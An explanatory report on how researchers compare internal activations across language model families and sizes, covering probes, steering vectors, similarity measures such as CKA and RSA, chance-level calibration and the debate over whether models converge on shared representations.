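# Internal representations across language model families and sizes, and what the differences mean for safety

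## What is compared: activations, model families and model sizes

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. In doing so, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. The model computes new activations for each input, while its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Two models can write the same answer through different activations.

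Safety researchers want to know whether the internals of language models differ systematically with developer and size, and whether a safety conclusion about one model holds for another. For example, if someone finds a pattern of activations that goes with lying in one model, a developer with a different model would want to know whether the same pattern appears there or whether the search has to start again. Most of the evidence comes from models with public weights and roughly 0.1 to 70 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot record activations inside closed models. Applying a result to frontier models, the most capable at a given time, is usually an extrapolation.

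### One sentence through a transformer

Almost every model in this literature is a decoder-only transformer, a network that predicts each piece of text from the pieces before it. For example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

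First a tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer as two additions. Leaving out a rescaling step before each, they are:

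x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer. Heads can't draw on later positions, so only the last position (here the final "to") has access to the whole sentence, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The information needed to predict "Mary" therefore has to reach that position.

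The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. It computes MLP(x) = W_down · f(W_up · x), where W_up and W_down are matrices and f is a simple nonlinear function. Many researchers interpret the MLP as a key-value store, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) explains. In this interpretation, W_up compares x with a large set of stored patterns, and W_down adds one vector to the stream for each pattern that matches.

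After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. Researchers can apply the unembedding matrix to the stream partway through the network to see which tokens score highest at that point.

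### What researchers look for in the activations

A representation is the vector of activations that a model computes for an input at a given layer and token position, for example the residual stream at the final "to" after GPT-2 small's ninth layer. Such a vector is unreadable on its own, but it is useful because some concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible vectors, with more of the concept further along the direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found evidence that sufficiently large models separate true statements from false ones in this way. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible reason for many models to do so. True statements may tend to appear alongside other true statements, in which case telling true from false helps to predict the text that follows. The paper's one-layer toy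 model, trained on such data, first memorised individual facts and only later developed a truth direction.

The fullest example from a large commercial model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then ran the stories back through the model. To get an "afraid" direction, they averaged the residual stream over the "afraid" stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and did some cleaning. Multiplying this direction by the unembedding matrix gives high scores to tokens such as "panic" and "terror".

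A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. The emotion directions can serve as probes. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the number of milligrams in a message about a dose of Tylenol, the readings changed with the danger. A probe that is free to fit its training labels can succeed even on random vectors, so van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, penalised complexity in the probes they used to look for parts of speech and sentence structure.

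A good probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers add a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations during a run and observe the output. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

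All of these methods start from a concept the researcher has picked, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns directions, called features, that a person then tries to name. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few features out of a large set. For example, one feature might be active on any name that appears for the second time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used sparse features to study the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, which got 79.7% of that study's prompts right.

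A circuit is the set of attention heads and layers that together carry out one task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. Some of them, active at the second "John", detect that the name is a repeat. Others, active at the final "to", reduce the weight that later heads give to "John". A last group then puts most of its weight on "Mary" and copies the name to the output. To check this, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, and the model kept most of its ability to do the task. However, the circuit failed their hardest tests, and it leaves out the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when all MLPs after the first layer are disabled. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy "Mary", other heads that had been idle began copying it instead. This makes circuits harder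 to compare between models, because the parts researchers find depend on which parts they have switched off.

### Base, instruct and compact models

Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns this into an instruct (or chat) model that answers requests. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes post-training the Llama models in several rounds, using example answers, the best of several generated answers, and pairs of better and worse answers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) could not simply ask their base models for a favourite animal, so in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* they had the models continue the words "My favorite animal is the". A base model and its instruct version share an architecture, a tokenizer and all of pretraining, which makes them one of the cleaner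 pairs to compare among models that anyone can download.

Many of the models people actually run are compact ones, which developers make from larger models in three ways.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The student can train on text the teacher generated, which provides one token at each position. It can also train on the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which is about 50,000 numbers per position for the models Tang and colleagues used. Probabilities carry far more information, but using them requires access to the teacher's probabilities and tokenizers that largely match, whereas text can be collected through an ordinary chat window. In a hybrid method, the student generates the text and the teacher provides probabilities for it.

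Pruning removes parts of a network. Width pruning shortens the vectors or removes parts within layers, while depth pruning removes whole layers. NVIDIA recommends width pruning for models of up to 15 billion parameters, followed by retraining through distillation. Quantisation keeps every part but stores the numbers with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 16. Silicon Republic's *Meta releases compact versions of Llama 3.2 AI models* (2024) reports that the quantised versions of two small Llama models are 56% smaller than the originals and use 41% less memory. Meta has also used both methods on a safety tool, shrinking a version of Llama Guard, its filter for harmful prompts and answers, from 2,858 megabytes to 438.

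### What "family" and "size" bundle together

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share most of their architecture, tokenizer, training data and recipe. Size is the number of parameters. Models that differ in family or size differ in more than one variable.

Take two of the models that Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 28 layers and a width of 1,536. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They come from different companies, which used different data, different tokenizers and different training recipes. The tokenizers may cut the same sentence into different numbers of pieces, so that "the fifth token" is not the same thing in both. Even the word "architecture" covers a string of small decisions, such as how a model rescales its vectors or whether attention and MLP run one after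 the other or side by side. If the two models represent fear differently, nothing in the comparison reveals which of these things is responsible. (Nor can anyone subtract a vector of 1,536 numbers from one of 4,096, which is why researchers rely on similarity scores computed over a shared set of inputs.)

Agreement between such models is easier to interpret than disagreement. If two models this different organise a concept in the same way, the similarity cannot depend on their having the same tokenizer or number of layers. It might still depend on data, because many training corpora draw on the same web crawls.

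The similarity between two models' representations might also depend on whether one was made from the other. Meta made its Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them on the output probabilities of the Llama 3.1 8B and 70B models. Jeong uses Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B as a within-family pair to see whether lineage matters independently of size. Because the 3B model was pruned from the 8B model, we can't infer from a resemblance between them what two separately trained Llama models would share.

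Larger models are usually wider and deeper, and developers often train them on more text, which complicates comparisons by size. The parameter count also depends on whether it includes the embedding and unembedding matrices. In Pythia, a research suite from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the smallest model has 70 million parameters but only 19 million outside these matrices, while the 12-billion model, the largest, has 11.3 billion. The largest model is therefore about 170 times the size of the smallest by the counts in their names, and about 600 times without the matrices.

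### Suites that separate the causes

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) notes that off-the-shelf models vary in data, optimiser and modelling decisions all at once. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models that differ in only one respect. Most of this work uses three public suites.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and saved 154 snapshots of each during training. They trained a second set of eight on a version of the corpus with near-duplicates removed. Size is not the only difference between the models within a set. The learning rate falls as the models grow, and depth does not rise steadily. The 410-million model has 24 layers, while the 1-billion model has only 16 but is twice as wide. The models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters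 both have 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, so comparing them mainly shows the effect of width.

When every model in a suite trains on the same amount of data, the small ones see more tokens per parameter. At 300 billion tokens each, the smallest Pythia saw about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. This can hurt small models, and van der Wal and colleagues saw accuracy drop late in training for most of their small models. DataDecide instead gives every model 100 tokens per parameter, so the amount of data grows with size. No suite can hold both the amount and the ratio constant as size changes. If a trend with size appears in only one of the two designs, the data may be causing it.

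PolyPythia shows how much models differ by chance. It has ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size use the same recipe but different random seeds, which change both the starting weights and the order of the data. Comparisons between families need this baseline, because a difference between Llama and Qwen means little unless it exceeds what a change of seed produces. On multiple-choice questions, the answers from two runs of the same recipe agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the fifty runs, both at 410 million parameters, were outliers with sudden jumps in training loss.

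The suite also includes extra runs at 160 million parameters, intended to vary only the data order or only the starting weights. Tang and colleagues needed this contrast to study subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from apparently unrelated data. They found that the released "weight-seed" models did not have different starting weights, so they trained two replacements. Earlier findings that rely on the released weight-seed models are worth rechecking.

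DataDecide varies the training corpus, which makes it possible to compare the representations of two models that differ in little else. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora and 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Some corpora come from different sources, and others are the same source with one ingredient removed, such as computer code or Reddit posts. Below the largest size, the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the planned computation, so full comparisons between seeds are possible only at 1 billion parameters. The models were built to help developers choose training data using small experiments, and ranking the corpora at 150 million parameters predicted the better of two corpora at 1 billion about 80% of the time.

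None of the three suites varies the tokenizer or the architecture while holding everything else fixed. Their largest model has 12 billion parameters, and the models that vary in seed or corpus have at most 1 billion.

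## How similarity between two models is measured, and how scores mislead

To compare two models, researchers give both the same n inputs, for example 1,024 sentences, and record one vector per input from a chosen layer of each model. They stack the first model's vectors into a table X, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and the second model's vectors into a table Y. Row 7 in both tables comes from the same sentence. A similarity measure computes a single number from the two tables.

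Models are compared using one vector per sentence, because vectors for individual tokens would not match up between models with different tokenizers. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) used only the vector at the last token of each prompt, because every model is about to predict the next token there. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) averaged the vectors for all the tokens in a sentence. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give different results.

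### Why the coordinates do not line up

With the rows matched, it might seem natural to compare the columns one by one, coordinate 300 in one model with coordinate 300 in the other. This fails even when the models have the same width, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Suppose someone rotates every vector in the stream with the same matrix Q, so that x becomes Qx, and replaces each matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ. Each layer then computes WQᵀQx, which equals Wx, exactly as before. If the matrices that write to the stream get the matching rotation, the model produces the same output for every prompt, although almost every number in its activations has changed. (This is exact only if the rescaling step before each layer treats all coordinates alike.)

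Two training runs could therefore reach the same solution in different rotations, and a column-by-column comparison would show no similarity. A useful measure has to give the same score however the tables are rotated. Researchers must choose what else it should ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six kinds of change that a measure might ignore, from reordering the coordinates to applying any invertible linear map and adding a constant vector. A measure that ignores more kinds of change treats more pairs of models as identical.

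### Five measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, starts from distances within each model. For every pair of inputs i and j, it takes the distance D between their vectors, often 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It then ranks the pairs from closest to farthest in each model and correlates the two rankings:

RSA = Spearman correlation between D_X(i, j) and D_Y(i, j), over all pairs i < j

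Suppose three sentences are about a cat, a dog and interest rates. In one model, the cat and dog sentences are 0.1 apart, cat and rates 0.5, and dog and rates 0.6. In another model, the same distances are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The distances rank in the same order in both models, so RSA is 1, even though in the second model the cat sentence is almost as close to the interest rates sentence as to the dog sentence.

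Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products, and their sizes count as well as their order. The first step is to subtract each model's average vector from all its rows. Then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are two tables with n rows and n columns, in which entry (i, j) is the dot product of the vectors for inputs i and j. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, with each sum running over all i and j:

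CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at which inputs are close together. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first model, and N_Y(i) is the same for the second, then:

overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Orthogonal Procrustes tries to turn one model's vectors into the other's. It finds the rotation Q (reflections are allowed too) that brings Y closest to X, and the distance that remains is the result:

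Procrustes distance = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A rotation can't change the number of entries in a vector, so vectors from models of different widths need padding or compression first.

A fitted linear map replaces Q with any matrix M, which can also stretch and shear, and minimises ‖X − YM‖². The researcher must then test how well YM predicts X on inputs that were not used to fit M. With 1,024 fitting inputs and a width of 4,096, each column of M has 4,096 adjustable numbers to match only 1,024 values in X, so a perfect fit almost always exists, even between unrelated models. The result also depends on the direction of the map, since predicting the first model from the second may be easier than the reverse.

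| Measure | What the score depends on | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with cosine distance | Order of all pairwise distances | Rotation, overall scale, sizes of the distances |
| Linear CKA | Sizes of all pairwise dot products | Rotation, overall scale, a constant added to every vector |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which k inputs are closest to each input | Rotation, overall scale, sizes of the distances, everything outside the neighbourhood |
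| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | Rotation; also scale and a constant shift, if the researcher removes them first |
| Fitted linear map | How well one model's vectors predict the other's | Rotation, scale and any invertible stretching of the predicting model |

Measures that all ignore rotation and scale can still disagree about which models are similar. Klabunde and colleagues used four such measures to compare eleven base models of about 7 billion parameters on prompts that test common sense. The similarity patterns from different measures correlated at only 0.35 on average. Falcon stood out as unusual under Procrustes and a neighbourhood measure, while GPT-J and OPT looked more unusual under the other two. The measures agreed better on programming prompts, with a correlation of 0.65, but the similarity patterns on those prompts correlated at only 0.34 with the patterns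 on common-sense prompts. A claim that two models are similar is therefore incomplete without the measure and inputs used.

### Agreeing on the whole but not up close

Wu and Khosla illustrate one of these disagreements with a toy case of 20 points in five clusters. We can think of the points as 20 sentences, four on each of five topics. They score local agreement with a version of RSA that keeps only pairs in which one sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models.

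In the first version, the two models arrange the four sentences within each topic identically but arrange the topics differently. For example, cooking might be next to gardening in one model and next to tax law in the other. Local agreement is a perfect 1.00 for k up to 3, while ordinary RSA is 0.14. Ordinary RSA mostly reflects how the topics are arranged, since 160 of the 190 sentence pairs span different topics.

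In the second version, the topics stay where they are and the sentences swap places within each topic. Ordinary RSA is now 0.93, but local agreement at k = 1 is −0.16. Anyone who looked only at the RSA score would conclude that the models were nearly identical.

Nearest-neighbour overlap can miss this too. If the topics are far apart, each sentence's three nearest neighbours in both models are the other three sentences on its topic, so overlap at k = 3 is perfect in both versions. Only a smaller k reveals the swapped sentences, so a "local" similarity score is hard to interpret without the neighbourhood size.

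Real models look more like the second version. Across 16 language models and two collections of web text, Wu and Khosla found local agreement of about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods, which covered 0.5% of the inputs, compared with about 0.53 for ordinary RSA. Part of the gap may be statistical, because a little noise can change the order of distances that are nearly equal. The gap still matters for safety work because a deception probe has to separate statements that differ in little except honesty. A high score that mostly reflects agreement about topics is weak evidence that two models make this finer distinction in the same way.

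### Wide models look similar by chance

A similarity score needs a chance baseline, the score that two unrelated representations would get. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for CKA and several other measures, this baseline is well above zero and rises with the width of the models.

A short calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose both models have width d and every entry of X and Y is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the models have nothing in common. The diagonals of K and L still hold the dot product of each vector with itself, which is always positive and about d. These large entries are in the same places in both tables, whatever the models have learned.

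In the numerator of CKA, each of the n diagonal positions contributes d² on average, and the other positions average out to zero, which gives nd². In the denominator, each squared diagonal entry averages d² + 2d, and each of the n(n − 1) squared off-diagonal entries averages d. The sum is nd(n + d + 1), and it is the same for both tables. So, for unrelated models:

CKA ≈ nd² / nd(n + d + 1) = d / (n + d + 1)

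Subtracting the average vector, which this calculation leaves out, changes the result to d/(n + d), but the scores in these examples stay the same to two decimal places. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would score about 0.43 if both were as wide as GPT-2 small (768) and about 0.80 if both were as wide as Llama 3.1 8B (4,096). A researcher who plotted CKA against model size would see a clear upward trend even though the models were unrelated.

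The inflation also occurs when the models are related. If each coordinate in one model had a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in the other, CKA would be 0.25 at any width with unlimited inputs. With 1,024 inputs, it would be 0.57 at width 768 and 0.85 at width 4,096.

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which usually makes the effective width smaller than the nominal one and the chance score lower than the formula suggests. But when Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of trained vision models on the same 1,024 images, the chance level still rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88). One remedy is to use more inputs. At width 4,096, about 41,000 would bring the chance score for the random case down to 0.09.

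Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem. If two models are unrelated and there are n inputs, the probability that one of an input's k neighbours in the first model is also among its k neighbours in the second is k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01 at any width. An overlap of 0.10 would therefore be ten times its chance level, whereas a CKA of 0.50 might be below the chance level for CKA, so the raw scores of the two measures can't be compared. RSA also stays near zero for unrelated models, because it leaves out the diagonal and uses a correlation, which compares each distance with the average. Procrustes scores for unrelated models do rise with width.

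### Searching many layers, and the shuffling correction

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every layer of the first with every layer of the second and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. Comparing more pairs raises the best score expected by chance.

Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected best score for unrelated models is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where μ is the average chance score, σ describes how much chance scores vary, M is the number of layer pairs and C is a constant. Going from 144 to 1,024 pairs raises the second term by only about 18%, so this effect is usually much smaller than the width effect. The two effects add up, however, because deeper models also tend to be wider.

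The same procedure corrects both:

1. Compute the score exactly as it will appear in the results, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model, so that each sentence in X meets a random sentence in Y. Use the same shuffle for all of its layers, and repeat the whole computation, including the search.
3. Do this at least 200 times.
4. Pool the shuffled scores with the real one, and find the threshold τ that about 95% of them do not exceed.
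5. Convert the real score s into a calibrated score, max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)). This applies to measures whose highest possible score is 1.

Shuffling destroys any correspondence between the models but leaves each model's width, depth and spread of activations unchanged. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the shuffled scores would cluster around 0.43 at the smaller width and 0.80 at the larger. Calibration then brings the raw scores of 0.57 and 0.85 to about 0.25, the true value. The shuffled comparison needs to repeat the complete procedure, including the choice of the best pair of layers. In simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best still produced inflated scores.

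If two models are unrelated, their calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. In a set with 50 stories for each of several emotions, they are not, so the shuffles need to preserve the grouping. The correction is fast enough to use routinely, since 200 shuffles of one CKA comparison took 20 milliseconds on an old consumer graphics card.

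Beating chance is easy, though. All 204 pairs of language and vision models that Gröger and colleagues compared did so. The size of the calibrated score and how it varies across pairs matter more. In this comparison, calibration removes most of the apparent rise in CKA with model capability but leaves the rise in neighbour overlap intact.

### When all activations point the same way

Shuffling does not help with anisotropy, the degree to which a model's activations all point in nearly the same direction. Jeong measures it as the average cosine similarity between activations for 20 unrelated sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday" and "Paris is the capital of France". A large coordinate shared by all the activations can cause it. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0, but if both gain a third coordinate of 100, their cosine becomes 0.9999. Subtracting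 the average vector fixes this case because the third coordinate is constant. If that coordinate varied a lot between inputs, it would still outweigh the other two after the subtraction.

Jeong used RSA to compare how twelve small models arrange 21 emotions. The base version of Google's Gemma-3 1B correlated at about 0.2 with each of the other eleven, including its own instruct version (0.19). Its anisotropy was also 0.997, while ten of the twelve models had anisotropies between 0.49 and 0.85. Jeong argues that the low correlations are a measurement failure rather than evidence that Gemma represents emotions differently, because a real difference would be unlikely to produce the same low score against eleven such varied models.

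Jeong first tried to repair the comparison by subtracting a baseline from all of Gemma's distances, to allow for its anisotropy, and dividing by their spread. This can't work, because a Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the distances, and rescaling doesn't change the order. For example, subtracting 0.001 from distances of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 and dividing by 0.001 turns them into 0, 1 and 3. A Pearson correlation doesn't change either, because its formula already removes the average and the spread. A repair has to change the vectors before anyone computes distances, for instance by removing the few directions that dominate them. Jeong did not try this, and recommends reporting each model's anisotropy and treating scores as unreliable when anisotropy is above 0.95.

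The diagnosis is plausible but not settled. Jeong had already subtracted the average emotion vector, and the distances between Gemma's remaining vectors varied more than in any other model, which suggests a few dominant coordinates rather than featureless noise. Gemma's instruct version also exceeds the proposed limit, at 0.982, yet it correlates at 0.53 to 0.63 with the other families. Rounding may also play a part. In Jeong's 16-bit arithmetic, the base model's activations became numerically unstable from about layer 12, and the emotion vectors came from layer 9. Rerunning the model at higher precision would be an easy check.

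### The extraction method can matter more than the model

All the measures so far assume that the vectors have already been extracted. Researchers must first choose how to extract a vector for a concept such as "afraid", and Jeong found that this choice can change the result more than switching to a different company's model.

Researchers commonly record a model's activations for an emotion in one of two ways. In comprehension, the model reads a passage about a frightened person, and the researcher records the activations at the last token. In generation, the model writes a story about fear, and the researcher records the activations partway through the writing. Jeong applied both methods to the same models and used RSA to compare the resulting arrangements of emotions. The correlation between the two methods was 0.09 in Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. By comparison,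 five model families correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 when Jeong used comprehension for all of them.

Differences within one approach can be just as large. Jeong compared two versions of the generation method that differed in eight settings, including the number of prompts, the layer, the token position, the use of a chat template and the choice of neutral baseline. Their results were almost uncorrelated (0.02 in Mistral and 0.03 in Llama). Two papers could therefore both call their method "generation-based" and report unrelated findings about the same model. Numerical precision also affected the results.

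These numbers come from only two models. The comprehension and generation vectors also came from different layers and used different baselines, so the low correlations do not isolate the effect of reading versus writing. The paper describes one of the two generation versions as 8-bit in one place and 16-bit in another, so precision may account for part of that result. One version produced ten stories from each of five templates, always choosing the most probable next token. Unless something else varied, the ten stories from each template would be identical, and an average over so few distinct texts could be unreliable. The safer conclusion is that emotion vectors from different studies are comparable only if the studies extracted them in the same way. The results do not justify concluding that models have two unrelated emotion geometries.

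### What a sound comparison reports

Even the best available measure would not remove the need for these details. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 measures on six tasks where there is a reasonable expectation of the right answer. For example, models trained on correct labels should resemble each other more than they resemble models trained on random labels. No measure was best in every case. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for models that process graphs.

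Even CKA, which ranked first for language models, was not reliable. One test used groups of BERT models, an older language model, trained to rate film reviews. Their training data contained planted shortcuts that gave away the right answer more often for some groups than for others. CKA scored 0.38 at telling these groups apart, where 1 is perfect. Scores also depended on how the data was prepared. Two forms of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first equalise the overall scale scored 0.49 and 0.86 at separating BERT models by how random their training labels were. The language models in these tests were fine-tuned classifiers of at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the ranking may not carry over to large chat models.

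A reader can judge a similarity claim if the study reports:

- the inputs, including how many there were and whether they differ in topic or in the finer distinction at issue;
- how the researchers got each vector, including the layer and the rule for choosing it, the token position or averaging, any centring or rescaling, and the numerical precision;
- one score for the overall arrangement and one for neighbourhoods, with the neighbourhood size;
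- the chance score from shuffling the complete procedure, including any search over layers;
- the anisotropy of each model at the layer used;
- how well a model agrees with itself when the researchers use a second set of inputs, and with another training run of the same recipe.

Shuffling gives the similarity scale a lower reference point, and agreement between training runs gives an upper one. Suites such as PolyPythia let researchers measure this agreement.

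## Whether models converge as they become more capable

If language models' internal representations become more similar as the models become more capable, findings about small open models should apply better to each new generation of frontier models. Researchers disagree about whether models converge, and most of the evidence comes from comparing language models with vision models rather than with other language models.

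### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they train on different data, with different objectives or on different kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either would recover the same world behind them.

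The argument has four premises:

- Photographs and text record the same world, so they contain the same regularities.
- Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so a model that learns more tasks has fewer options.
- If a best representation exists, a model with more capacity is more likely to reach it.
- A large model could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training favours simple ones, and this bias grows with size.

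Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised case. The model in the proof learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. At its best, the dot product of their vectors is:

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If thunder and lightning occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the fraction is 8 and its logarithm is about 2.1. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one photograph and exactly one description. Two photographs then occur together exactly as often as the two matching descriptions. A vision model and a language model would therefore arrive at the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. (Large language models predict the next token instead, so the proof does not cover them directly.)

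The original evidence from real models comes from two comparisons by Huh and colleagues. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of visual tasks had similar internal representations, while the weak ones varied more. They then gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The overlap between the two kinds of model in each input's ten nearest neighbours rose steadily with how well the language model predicted text, but it reached only 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and perfect agreement is 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

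### Objections to the premises

The proof needs images and descriptions to match one to one, but Huh and colleagues themselves give counterexamples. Words can't convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues also found that more detailed captions improved agreement, suggesting that enough detail might close the gap. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, where the RSA score between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the score between two good vision models.

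This objection does not apply to two language models, since both are trained on text. But their representations may be similar because much of that text is the same. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, and that the hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what a representation is about. Whether the shared structure comes from the world or from web crawls may not matter for reusing a finding from one model in another. But if it comes from web crawls, the representations of models trained on private or synthetic data could diverge however capable the models become.

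The premise about tasks is also incomplete, because tasks constrain only a model's outputs. Rotating the activations preserves the distances between inputs, and the next layer can undo the rotation, so the outputs stay the same. But Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the distances without changing the outputs. Training on more tasks therefore does not guarantee that two models will have the same geometry.

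More capacity helps models converge only if they are approaching the same optimum. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied two training objectives of the kind used in the proof. In a small mathematical model with unlimited data, the two learners have all distances in the same order, but the distances themselves differ. If a squared distance is D in one learner, the corresponding squared distance in the other is 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is the temperature setting. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73, so the second is no longer twice the first.

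A bias towards simplicity could still select one arrangement from many equivalent ones, but size alone may not provide that bias. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any dataset size met the thresholds for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, agreement became reliable from about 4,000 examples. More realistic image networks followed the theory only in part, since runs without weight decay still agreed on neighbours at the larger of two dataset sizes.

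These objections remove the guarantee of convergence, but models might still converge in practice.

### What remained after recalibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions on 204 pairs of models (12 language models and 17 vision models) and corrected the scores for chance. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

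Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. After calibration, a version of CKA that gives weight only to short distances showed no agreement between models, so even the distances between close neighbours did not match. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours.

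However, each of the 204 pairs contains one language model and one vision model, so the result does not establish whether language models have similar representations to each other. Two language models could both arrange dogs, cars and buildings as a vision model does and still represent honesty or intent differently, because photographs show little of either. Their representations could also be far more similar to each other than to a vision model's, because the two language models receive the same input.

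### Language models compared with each other

Earlier work found signs that different language models form similar representations. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes work in which sparse autoencoder features matched closely across models, and token embeddings had similar geometry in models from the same family.

In October 2026, Wu and Khosla compared 16 models, including older ones such as GPT-2 and recent ones from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Agreement between the models on web text rose steadily with neighbourhood size, from about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods to 0.31 when each covered a fifth of the sentences and 0.53 over all pairs.

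Wu and Khosla also tested what the agreement depends on. They measured distances between intact sentences in one model, and from intact sentences to altered ones in the other. One alteration removed a negation, changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". Mismatching the negation lowered agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. Agreement about topic alone should have changed little, because both versions mention a bicycle and a wheel. The models' shared geometry therefore seems to reflect whether a sentence affirms or denies something, which is encouraging for anyone looking for a representation of truth that several models share.

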